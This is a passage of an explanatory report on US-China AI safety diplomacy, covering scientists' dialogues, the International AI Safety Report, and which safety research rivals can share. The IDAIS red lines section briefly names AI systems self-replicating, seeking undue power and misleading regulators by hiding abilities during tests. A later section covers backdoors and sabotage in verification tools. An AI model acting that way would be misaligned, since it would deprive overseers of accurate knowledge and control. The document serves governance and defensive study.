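Four days after the Lima meeting, the United States hosted the first gathering of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They planned to compare testing methods and run joint tests. All of them except Kenya had belonged to the smaller group that discussed testing at Bletchley without China, so the network largely grew out of that group.

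China also had no obvious body to send until CnAISDA appeared in February 2025. A few weeks earlier, RAND had argued that the lack of such a body need not prevent contact, because several Chinese institutions were already doing similar work and some of their senior staff had expressed concern about global risks.

The best argument for including China was the American institute's own aim of having good safety practices "globally adopted to the greatest extent possible". That is hard to achieve without one of the two countries that build the most advanced systems. RAND also argued that experts need to know each other before a crisis. Earlier contact helped the United States share permissive action links for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, and the lack of it was an obstacle when Washington considered sharing them with China and Pakistan. American officials could also learn from China,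 since all three of its AI regulations at the time required companies to report incidents.

Opponents could point out that a joint test might help a rival attack, because a test of whether a model can break into computer networks can also help train a model to do so. A safer system may also encourage its owner to take more risks. American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them, and RAND saw a similar danger if China's military came to trust its AI more.

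Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these methods themselves in time, but RAND thought even a few months' lead could matter. It therefore suggested that the United States talk to China about subjects like incident reporting and risk management, and be wary of technical work. This approach would have allowed Chinese observers at some of the network's meetings, but not Chinese partners in its tests.

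### DeepSeek, Paris and the renamed institute

President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's main order on AI safety within hours, according to China Focus. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. On the same day DeepSeek released R1, which apparently needed far less computing power than the best American models.

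Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry but added that Americans would benefit from DeepSeek's efficiency (Brundage and Werner, 2025, *America First Meets Safety First*). Others in Washington were more alarmed. On 29 January Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions, with no exception for safety research.

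R1 also gave both sides of the debate over chip controls something to cite. Brundage and Werner argue that a shortage of chips pushed Chinese researchers to use them more efficiently. In their view, the controls had slowed China down but could not stop it from building very powerful systems, so Washington should compete and cooperate at the same time. McGuire agrees that the controls delayed China, but he believes that closing loopholes could extend the American lead from eight months in 2026 to 18 or 24 months. He thinks Beijing would then have a reason to negotiate seriously.

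The third summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned other governments against relying on technology from authoritarian states, though he did not name China.

China signed the Paris summit's closing declaration, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, along with about 60 other countries and blocs. The United States and Britain refused. Unlike Vance, the British government objected that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. China's signature is weak evidence that it was more willing than Washington to restrain its developers, because the declaration was voluntary and contained little about the catastrophic risks described in the Bletchley text. Both governments had signed at Bletchley, but only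 the United States signed at Seoul and only China signed at Paris.

When the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would now also defend American companies against foreign rules that the Commerce Department considered burdensome. Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the international network dropped "safety" from its name that December.

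Much of the technical work continued, however. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) found that the institutes had narrowed their work to cybersecurity and alignment, the problem of making systems act as their developers intend. Foreign researchers might still want to work with them on these subjects, but a Chinese official considering an offer to collaborate would now be dealing with a centre whose stated purpose included American dominance.

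### Why the governments kept disagreeing

American officials did not want to discuss chip controls because they feared that China would use safety talks to win concessions. Sullivan defended the controls in Lima, saying that they covered a very small share of trade and kept advanced chips from being used against the United States and its allies. Singer also opposes trading "chips for safety", although he supports talks about extreme risks.

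Chinese officials considered the controls an AI issue. Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called them the greatest constraint on the country's AI development, and Beijing saw little reason to leave them out of talks about AI. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, doubted that the two governments could ever fully separate AI talks from the rest of their relationship. The governments did so when they agreed on a single sentence about nuclear weapons, but not during the day of talks in Geneva.

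The two governments also meant different things by "safety". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and Chinese regulators use it for political content as well as technical failures. Biden's officials wanted to talk about extreme risks, such as people losing control of a system. Sullivan found that his Chinese counterparts considered these risks abstract, because they were more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in building a machine that could match people at every intellectual task. China had acknowledged the danger of losing control at Bletchley, so the disagreement was mostly about how urgent it was. The American side later replaced "safety" with "security". China Focus argues that "safety" suggests a danger both countries share, while "security" suggests an advantage over a rival.

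Each side also suspected the other of using safety to slow it down. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". Some Chinese military strategists believe the Soviet Union weakened itself by making arms control concessions, according to McGuire, and a country that is behind has more reason to worry about a freeze.

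Many in Washington believe that China got the better of the United States when it joined the World Trade Organization, and again in an agreement on hacking with the Obama administration. Some officials also wondered whether China's emphasis on practical applications concealed a programme to build more general AI. The fear of delay grew under Trump. According to Werbach, Biden's officials thought the United States could lead the AI race but not necessarily win it, while Trump's believed that it could and should win. If the winner gains a lasting advantage, even a short pause for safety could be very damaging.

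Neither government could easily have reassured the other. Inspectors can count missiles, but Sullivan points out that it is much harder to count algorithms or discover everything an algorithm can do. Brundage and Werner wanted Washington to begin by assuring Beijing that it would not use AI to undermine the Communist Party's hold on power, because a frightened Chinese leadership might cut corners on safety to catch up. They published this proposal on 23 April 2025, during a trade war and three days before the scientists met in Singapore.

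## Scientists' dialogues and Chinese safety work before Singapore

Several of the scientists who met in Singapore in April 2025 had been writing joint statements on the dangers of AI for eighteen months. Song and colleagues list eight planners of that meeting, six of whom had signed at least one statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), an unofficial series that began in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang had signed all three statements issued by then, Xue Lan two, and Max Tegmark one.

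### The first dialogue, near Oxford

Bengio and Russell convened the first dialogue with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, professors at Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Russell's research centre at Berkeley organised the meeting with FAR.AI, an American non-profit, and the Ditchley Foundation.

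The participants released their statement on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories. Four of them held posts at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. All the signatories agreed that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, and that coordinated research and regulation were critical to preventing it.

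They also called on governments to have independent auditors examine the most advanced models and to require developers to register any model above a set level of capability, including open-source copies. Developers, they said, should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The 28 governments at Bletchley accepted much the same account of the danger that week but agreed to none of these measures. The scientists could go further partly because they would not have to carry out what they proposed. Registering open-source copies, for example, would seriously burden the Chinese companies that release their models' weights.

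### Beijing and the five red lines

After working on the Ditchley meeting, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. It began as a project of FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Its known donors are Western philanthropists. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, recommended two grants to the forum totaling $1,167,513, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a 2024 gift of $500,000 for the dialogues from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Packard Foundation added $450,000 in 2025 and 2026, after the first three meetings. The forum takes no money from AI companies, so they can't influence it through funding. But some of its donors give specifically to reduce extreme risks from AI, which may have helped keep the agenda on those risks.

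The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as partner. Xue Lan signed for the first time, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks based in Canada. The chief executives of the Chinese companies Zhipu and RealAI also signed, along with the head of research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

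At Ditchley the scientists had asked for "clear red lines" without saying where to draw them. In Beijing they proposed five, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out as limits on what any AI system may do:

- It should not copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- It should not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
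- It should not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- It should not be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- It should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

Enforcing the other four lines depends on the last, because a regulator cannot enforce a limit if a system can hide its abilities during a test. All five are hard to apply as written. "Unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" set no threshold, and a company that uses one model to help build the next could claim to comply with the first line by having an engineer approve each step. The signatories recognised this problem and wanted researchers to develop ways of measuring the lines before any system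 came close to crossing them. They put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would stay within the limits.

They suggested enforcing the rules through an international audit of each country's regulations, with access to global markets depending on the result. They also wanted visiting-researcher programmes and more joint conferences on safety. American visa rules already barred some Chinese researchers from such visits, and a year later the United States put the meeting's Beijing host on its Entity List.

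On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described the officials' presence as a sign of tacit endorsement. The officials were at least willing to let the meeting take place in their capital, but the press release doesn't name any of them or mention any promise.

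### Venice

The third dialogue met in Venice in early September 2024. Its partner, the American think tank the Berggruen Institute, provided its building there. The Chinese signatories included Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Yi Zeng and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie. Other signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Song, former Irish president Mary Robinson and Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman. The two Singaporean signatories were Ong Chen Hui of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which later helped to write the Singapore Consensus, and Kwok-Yan Lam, the head of Singapore's AI safety institute. Both contributed to the Singapore meeting seven months later.

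IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked governments to "carve out" AI safety as an area for academic and technical cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities. It made three proposals.

The first was emergency preparedness. Each country would have an authority that registers advanced models and collects incident reports. These authorities would meet in an international body and agree on contingency plans and "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger a response fixed in advance.

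The second was a safety assurance framework. Experts would first set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. A government could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release, because systems can behave differently once they interact with users and with each other.

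The third was research on verification, to find ways for a government to check safety claims by developers or other governments without trusting them. The scientists mentioned independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted researchers from several countries to develop these methods and try to break them, since neither side would rely on a tool that only the other had tested. New funds would pay for the work and, according to the official text, should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research. The version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* set the target at one third, perhaps because the signatories were still revising the wording.

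The research proposal was the easiest of the three to act on without governments, because scientists could start by agreeing on which problems to study. Registering and approving models required laws. By April 2025 governments had created neither the international body nor the funds.

The participants nevertheless claimed some influence. Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the conveners, said that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a reference in making policy. He named no law or regulation in the remark, which the organisers published in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, compared the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 and helped prepare several arms control treaties. The first of those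 treaties came six years after Pugwash began, so it is too early to judge the comparison after three meetings in eleven months.

The idea of red lines did spread. Participants in a fourth dialogue repeated the demand in Shanghai in July 2025, and that September more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and experts called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025).

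### The International AI Safety Report

A few dozen people reached a common position through the dialogues, and the *International AI Safety Report* gave researchers in both countries a shared body of evidence. Governments at the Bletchley summit had agreed to support this scientific review of advanced AI, and Bengio became its chair. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

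Ninety-six experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). A group of researchers wrote the text, and a panel of government nominees advised them. China nominated Yi Zeng, who had signed all three IDAIS statements. The United States nominated Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Russell and Song were senior advisers, and Zhipu was among the companies that reviewed the draft.

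The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates, and which techniques can reduce them. It recommends no policies. The British government paid for the staff and ran the secretariat, but agreed that the scientists should have full control of the content. The experts acknowledged that they still disagreed on several points. A Chinese or an American scientist could therefore cite the report without endorsing the other government's policy, or Britain's. The Singapore planners took their definition of general-purpose AI from the report and drew on it for the list of research problems. Two of their writing coordinators, Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper, had helped produce the report.

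Chinese experts contributed less to this common literature than Western ones did, and mostly advised on a text that others had written. Nearly all the writers worked at Western institutions. The exceptions included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and a researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

Song and colleagues describe the 2025 report as "backed by 33 governments", while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the number for the next edition as 29. Only one government left between the two editions. The figure of 33 includes the 30 countries that nominated members of the 2025 panel and three international organisations (the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries). The figure of 29 excludes the organisations. The panel list in *International AI Safety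 Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contains the same three organisations and every country from the year before except the United States. "Backed" is also a strong word, since the governments nominated experts who gave technical feedback, and the report does not claim to represent any government's views.

The United States probably left between November 2025 and February 2026, when the new edition was released. An update in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still listed 30 countries in November. Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to support the new edition. Washington gave no public reason, and Time magazine, quoted in the newsletter essay *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), wrote that it "remains unclear" whether the objection was to the content or to international projects in general.

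A vote at the United Nations that same month makes the second explanation more likely. The General Assembly appointed a separate scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. The American delegate said her government would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes", as quoted in Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. That objection applies less well to Bengio's report, which has no authority over anyone.

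American scientists and companies continued to work on the report after their government left. Russell remained a senior adviser, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the reviewers. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also stayed, and China kept its place on the panel, but no Chinese company reviewed the 2026 edition.

### New commitments and institutions in China

Chinese laboratories and companies were meanwhile making their own safety plans. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed what he called the 45-degree law, under which safety should improve as fast as capability. The name refers to the diagonal on a graph of safety against capability. He suggested yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits, much like the early-warning thresholds that the Venice signatories proposed two months later.

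In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary AI safety commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank that also writes technical standards, organised them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) gives the headings of the six commitments: setting up safety teams, testing models, protecting data, securing infrastructure, being open about models, and advancing research on frontier safety, including the safety of AI agents and robots. None of these headings matches the central promise that Zhipu and other developers had made in Seoul, to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks within set limits.

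When CAICT revised the commitments in July 2025, it added a promise to take part in international dialogue and asked companies to assess how people might abuse their systems in high-risk situations. It also removed references to agents and robots and did not specify which frontier risks it meant. Five more companies joined. By then, CAICT had collected 43 examples of how signatories were carrying out their promises, but Concordia AI found them too general to show what any particular company did.

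CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes, followed in February 2025. Because it was a coalition of existing institutions, China could present it in Paris without first building a new agency, but it was unclear who could speak for the whole coalition. Its leaders said it had government backing, and an official confirmed this in July 2025 at CnAISDA's first major public event since its launch. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at China's economic planning agency, said there that the institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government".

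On 25 April 2025, the day before the Singapore meeting, Xi Jinping also led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials. Such sessions usually combine an expert's lecture with a speech by Xi, and they show lower officials what the leadership considers important. Xi spoke mainly about self-reliance in chips and software and about applying AI across the economy. But he also said that AI brings risks China has never faced, and he called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies.

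The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. At the World AI Conference three months later, Zheng warned that AI systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. Concordia AI thought this notable because he had not previously spoken in public about such risks. His lecture to the Politburo is not public, so it is unclear whether he gave its members the same warning.

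### Concern and diplomacy

American officials who remembered the Geneva talks had reason to doubt that Beijing took these dangers seriously. China has much to gain from appearing to take them seriously, because being seen as a responsible power in AI weakens the case for excluding it from technology and from international bodies. CnAISDA made its debut at a foreign summit and at first did more to represent China abroad than to test models. In July 2025 the World AI Conference issued an action plan that proposed shared safety tests and exchanges of information about threats, but named no government body to carry them out. At the same conference China proposed a global AI organisation headquartered in Shanghai, and Chinese ministers talked mostly about developing countries' access to the technology.

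Diplomacy explains the scientists' behaviour less well. Yao, Zeng and both Zhangs signed a warning about existential risk in October 2023, more than a year before China had a safety association to promote. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, published a framework with red lines for dangers such as self-replication and deception, and the laboratory's researchers tested 18 leading models against the framework's warning signs. The laboratory could have stopped at a declaration if it had wanted only good publicity. Much of this information comes from Concordia AI, which has an interest in the work's success, but other researchers can examine the published tests.

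The evidence about officials is more mixed. Speeches to an international conference in Shanghai are poor evidence of private belief because foreigners are part of the audience. The Politburo session is better evidence because its main audience was the party itself. It suggests that China's leaders consider AI risky but give more weight to developing it. They could hold that view sincerely and still use it in diplomacy. A more demanding test would be whether Beijing would give up something important for safety, such as by delaying a competitive Chinese model that had failed a safety test. Neither the company commitments nor the IDAIS statements obliged anyone to do that, and American companies' safety pledges were also voluntary.

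The interest has at least lasted. In November 2026 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who had both contributed to the first Singapore Consensus, led a new report on frontier risks for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with government backing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and China's large state telecommunications companies. A sceptic could still see the report as diplomacy, given its publisher. But motives matter less for a joint research agenda than for a treaty, because an American laboratory can repeat a published Chinese experiment without knowing why anyone paid for it.

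## Which safety research rivals can share

An American laboratory that repeats a published Chinese experiment takes almost no risk. A joint project is riskier because the partners may have to exchange unpublished methods, data or access to their computers. On 17 April 2025, nine days before the Singapore meeting, Bucknall and colleagues published an analysis of which kinds of technical safety research rivals could do together at an acceptable risk. They drew on game-theoretic work about how states cooperate and compete, and they do not claim that their list of risks is complete.

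### Four risks

Joint safety research may also advance AI capabilities everywhere, an effect called a capability externality. Some changes make a system both safer and more capable, and some safety methods make a system suitable for tasks it would not have been trusted with before. A country that hoped to be the only one with such a system loses that advantage even if its rival gains no more than it does. Bucknall and colleagues add that capability externalities could be a reason not to do some research even alone.

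Joint research may also advance the rival's capabilities in particular. This matters most to the country that is ahead, or thinks it is. Its rival could catch up by applying the results, or by learning from the people, data and computers involved in the project. A method that improves every model equally advances capabilities everywhere but does not help the rival catch up.

A project can also expose sensitive information that isn't about AI. For example, to estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's computer networks, researchers need to know where those networks are weak, and a foreign partner would learn this too.

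Finally, a partner may use the project to do harm. It could hide a backdoor (a secret means of access or control) in software that both sides will rely on, or divert shared computers to another purpose.

### Four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues assessed these risks in four areas where international work had already begun or had prominent supporters. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check a claim about an AI system or its hardware. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use, and evaluations are tests of what a system can do and how safely it behaves. The table gives the paper's ratings and the main reason for each.

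| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's capabilities | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it checks claims about a system and does not improve the system | Minimal: partners can restrict checks to facts they both already know | Minimal to moderate: work on hardware may reveal how it is built | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor and fake compliance |
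| Protocols | Minimal: partners write down existing knowledge | Minimal: partners can keep to knowledge they share | Minimal: partners can leave out national security topics | Minimal: nobody needs access to an AI system, though states sometimes use standards for their own ends |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help with capability research | Minimal to moderate: the rival can use the tools too, but its partners may notice | Moderate: partners may have to describe existing national systems | Moderate: a partner could misuse computers or plant backdoors |
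| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: ways of drawing out a model's best performance may improve it a little | Minimal to moderate: the rival may learn those techniques | Moderate: weapons and cyber tests need specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint tests may give a rival access to a model, though abuse would probably not go unnoticed |

No rating is worse than moderate, and the paper does not advise rivals to avoid any of the four areas. But each rating covers a whole field, and the differences within a field may be larger than those between fields. For example, tests for biased answers and for knowledge of nerve agents are both evaluations, but only the bias test would be easy to share.

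Verification suits cooperation between rivals because the partners can decide beforehand what each of them will learn. Researchers who try to discover what data a developer used to train a model may uncover secrets, but if they only confirm that the developer used a data set it has already named, they learn little else. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly observation aircraft over each other's territory, similarly limited what they could learn by allowing only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. Formal verification is an exception, because researchers trying to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification may find properties that its own developers did not know about.

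Protocols are even better suited to cooperation, because the partners only have to organise what they already know. They can agree on which incidents to report. They can also agree on how companies should protect their model weights, without any company having to reveal its own defences. Bucknall and colleagues also put joint reviews of evidence, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, in this group.

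The main danger with protocols is political. World Trade Organization rules require members to use international standards in place of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. Chinese companies have promoted standards that suit them at the International Telecommunication Union, and China could then cite the trade rules to justify enforcing those standards on foreign companies. The paper treats this as an exception and says the most influential standards bodies still work well.

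The risk of sharing infrastructure varies more. Britain's safety institute and a Singaporean foundation have each released software for running AI tests, and the international network of safety institutes used both tools in a pilot exercise. Sharing such software probably reveals little. A shared computing cluster for safety research would be much more useful to a partner who wanted to train dangerous systems. It could also be slow to build. ITER, an international fusion project that includes rival powers, was nine years behind schedule when the paper came out.

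These ratings measure only risk. Bucknall and colleagues did not compare how much each area would improve safety, so a project rated low-risk might do little good.

### Measuring a training run

Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed to tell each other about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, this was the reporting threshold for general models in Biden's AI order.

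In this invented example, a company then declares that it used 10,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that on average, the run took about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the threshold. A verifier would have to check this calculation.

A joint team could design devices that record how much work a data centre's chips do, and a procedure for inspecting the site. A company might still hide chips elsewhere, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest spot checks of chip shipments as a backup.

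The project would hardly advance AI, because knowing the number of operations in a run does not help anyone train a better model. A rival could still learn something from the exact figure, such as how efficiently the company trains. The team could reduce this risk by having the device report only whether the run stayed below the threshold.

Hardware is more difficult because engineers may need to know a chip's design in detail to build a recorder into it, and inspectors who come to count chips may also see how the data centre protects itself. Some proposed devices would work with any chip design, so neither side would have to reveal its own.

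The partners would also have to guard against sabotage. Suppose the company really used 40,000 chips, but one of the engineers had hidden a flaw that made the recorder count only one operation in four. The recorder would still show 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, although the true total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. Inspectors might catch this by counting the chips. Bucknall and colleagues also recommend developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. This would help keep the work within the American export exemption for published research.

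A sensible first project would use chips that anyone can buy and leave out each side's best hardware and most secure sites. The risk would be low, but the benefit is still uncertain. Methods for verifying computing use were at an early stage in 2025, and they would have to withstand physical tampering before governments could rely on them.

### Testing for biological weapons knowledge

If American and Chinese specialists jointly wrote a test of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would consist of questions, reference answers and instructions for getting the best performance out of the model.

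The test itself would not make models more capable. Developers often compete for high scores on difficult public tests, but few would want to advertise a high score on this one.

Sharing the instructions is riskier. Language models did much better on many tasks when researchers told them to "think step by step", and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. A technique discovered while testing a model's weapons abilities could likewise improve a rival's models at other work. The score could also help a government that wanted a model with these abilities, because it would show whether its developers were making progress.

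The questions and answers are the most sensitive part of the test. To write good questions, specialists have to know where most people who try to make a weapon fail. Anyone who read the finished test could learn which steps those were and how to get past them. Each government might also learn what the other knew about particular pathogens.

If the partners then tested a company's unreleased model together, the visiting team would need special access to it. That team might copy or tamper with the model, though Bucknall and colleagues think this would be unlikely to go completely undetected.

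The two sides would also have to agree on what to measure. Biden's order focused on how much a model adds to what an attacker could already find on the internet. The Chinese benchmark that Siddiqui and colleagues examined put hazardous chemicals in the same category of illegal content as gambling and pornography. These approaches can give different results, because a model might refuse every question on a list of banned topics and still help an attacker who described each step as ordinary laboratory work.

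In a safer project, the partners would share the method, but each country would write its own questions and keep them secret. They could agree on how to recruit volunteers, what to compare their results with and how to report uncertainty. They could also share the software that runs the test. Early prototypes suggest that one side could test the other's model inside a secure computing environment without revealing its own questions.

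*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) also suggests moving to broader approaches to testing if direct technical exchanges are too risky. But Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers tests for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens, among the most valuable things the two countries could share. Sharing in this area can also do the most damage, so a government has to weigh the benefit against the risk.

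### Weighing the harm against the cost

A government that is deciding whether to share can compare three quantities. *H* is the shared harm avoided, meaning the damage that its own country escapes because the rival's AI is safer. *C* is the cost of any capability that the rival gains, and *I* is the cost of any sensitive information or access that it gives away. The government should share if:

*H* > *C* + *I*

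Suppose American officials believe there is a 4% chance that a Chinese AI system will cause a disaster costing the United States $500 billion. They expect sharing the full biological test to reduce that chance to 3%, so *H* is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. They put *C* at $1 billion. But they see a 2% chance that the questions will leak and help someone carry out an attack costing $400 billion, so *I* is $8 billion. Together, *C* and *I* come to $9 billion, which is more than *H*, so they should not share the test.

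Sharing only the method would do less good but also reveal less. The next table compares the options, again with invented figures.

| Joint project | *H* ($ billion) | *C* ($ billion) | *I* ($ billion) | Share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full biological test | 5 | 1 | 8 | No |
| Method of the biological test only | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Verifying a training run | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |

On these figures, the method for biological tests has a net benefit of $1 billion, compared with $0.7 billion for verification. Officials who looked only at risk would have chosen verification because its costs are lower, even though it is less useful.

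The result for the full test depends heavily on the chance of a leak. If the officials estimated it at less than 1% instead of 2%, *I* would fall below $4 billion and they should share. Nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely. The inequality is useful mainly because people who disagree have to say which quantity they disagree about.

### A technique that is 25% safer and 2% more capable

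Sheehan imagines a technique that would make a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable". He thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. But the two percentages measure different things, so the fact that 25 is much larger than 2 means little until someone puts a value on each gain.

Here "25 percent safer" means that the chance of a disaster falls by a quarter. With the figures above, it falls from 4% to 3%, and *H* is again $5 billion. If American officials value each 1% gain in Chinese capability at $1 billion, *C* is $2 billion and they should share the technique. At $3 billion, *C* is $6 billion and they should not. The break-even value is $2.5 billion, assuming that sharing the technique reveals no sensitive information.

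A leader who cares about relative advantage would look at how sharing a technique changes the American lead. Suppose American systems have a capability score of 110 and Chinese systems 100, and a new technique improves both by 2%. The scores become 112.2 and 102, and the lead grows slightly. Usually, though, the country that shares a technique already uses it. If that country is the United States, only the Chinese score rises, and the lead shrinks by a fifth, from 10 points to 8. If the American score were 103, the lead would shrink by two-thirds, from 3 points to 1.

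This leader might still share the technique if he feared a disaster more than he valued the lost points. A leader who cared only about the lead would refuse, because preventing a disaster that hurt both countries equally would not improve his lead. He might still agree to verify training runs, because he could then check that his rival was not overtaking him. Sheehan's judgment therefore holds only for governments that want to avoid harm to themselves even when their rival would suffer as much.

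### The nuclear precedents

Permissive action links, the nuclear weapon locks whose designs the United States shared with the Soviet Union, are an unusually easy case. Both countries would benefit from preventing an accidental nuclear detonation in either one. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. In the inequality, *H* was large and *I* was small. Adding a lock does not make a bomb more powerful, whereas AI developers often cannot separate safety from performance so easily.

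The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 more closely resembles the problem of measuring a training run. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but had not ratified it because they disagreed about verification. Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan said remote instruments could not show for certain whether a Soviet test had exceeded the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

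The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, a system that calculates the size of an explosion from how fast the shock wave crushes a buried cable. CORRTEX required access to the test site. The Soviet Union preferred to measure the seismic waves. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that each side planned to demonstrate its method at the other's test site.

American and Soviet specialists measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Both teams brought their own equipment to each test. One American shipment to Semipalatinsk weighed about 59 tonnes, according to *JVE at Nevada Test Site*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The measurements helped the governments agree on verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

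On the day of the second test, the White House announced that CORRTEX had proved effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). It had an interest in saying so, because it wanted Moscow to accept the method for routine use. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Joint Verification Experiment*).

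AI researchers could copy the design of this experiment. American and Chinese teams could each measure the same training run with their own instruments, so neither side would have to trust a tool the other had built. They could then compare the results and look for the causes of any difference.

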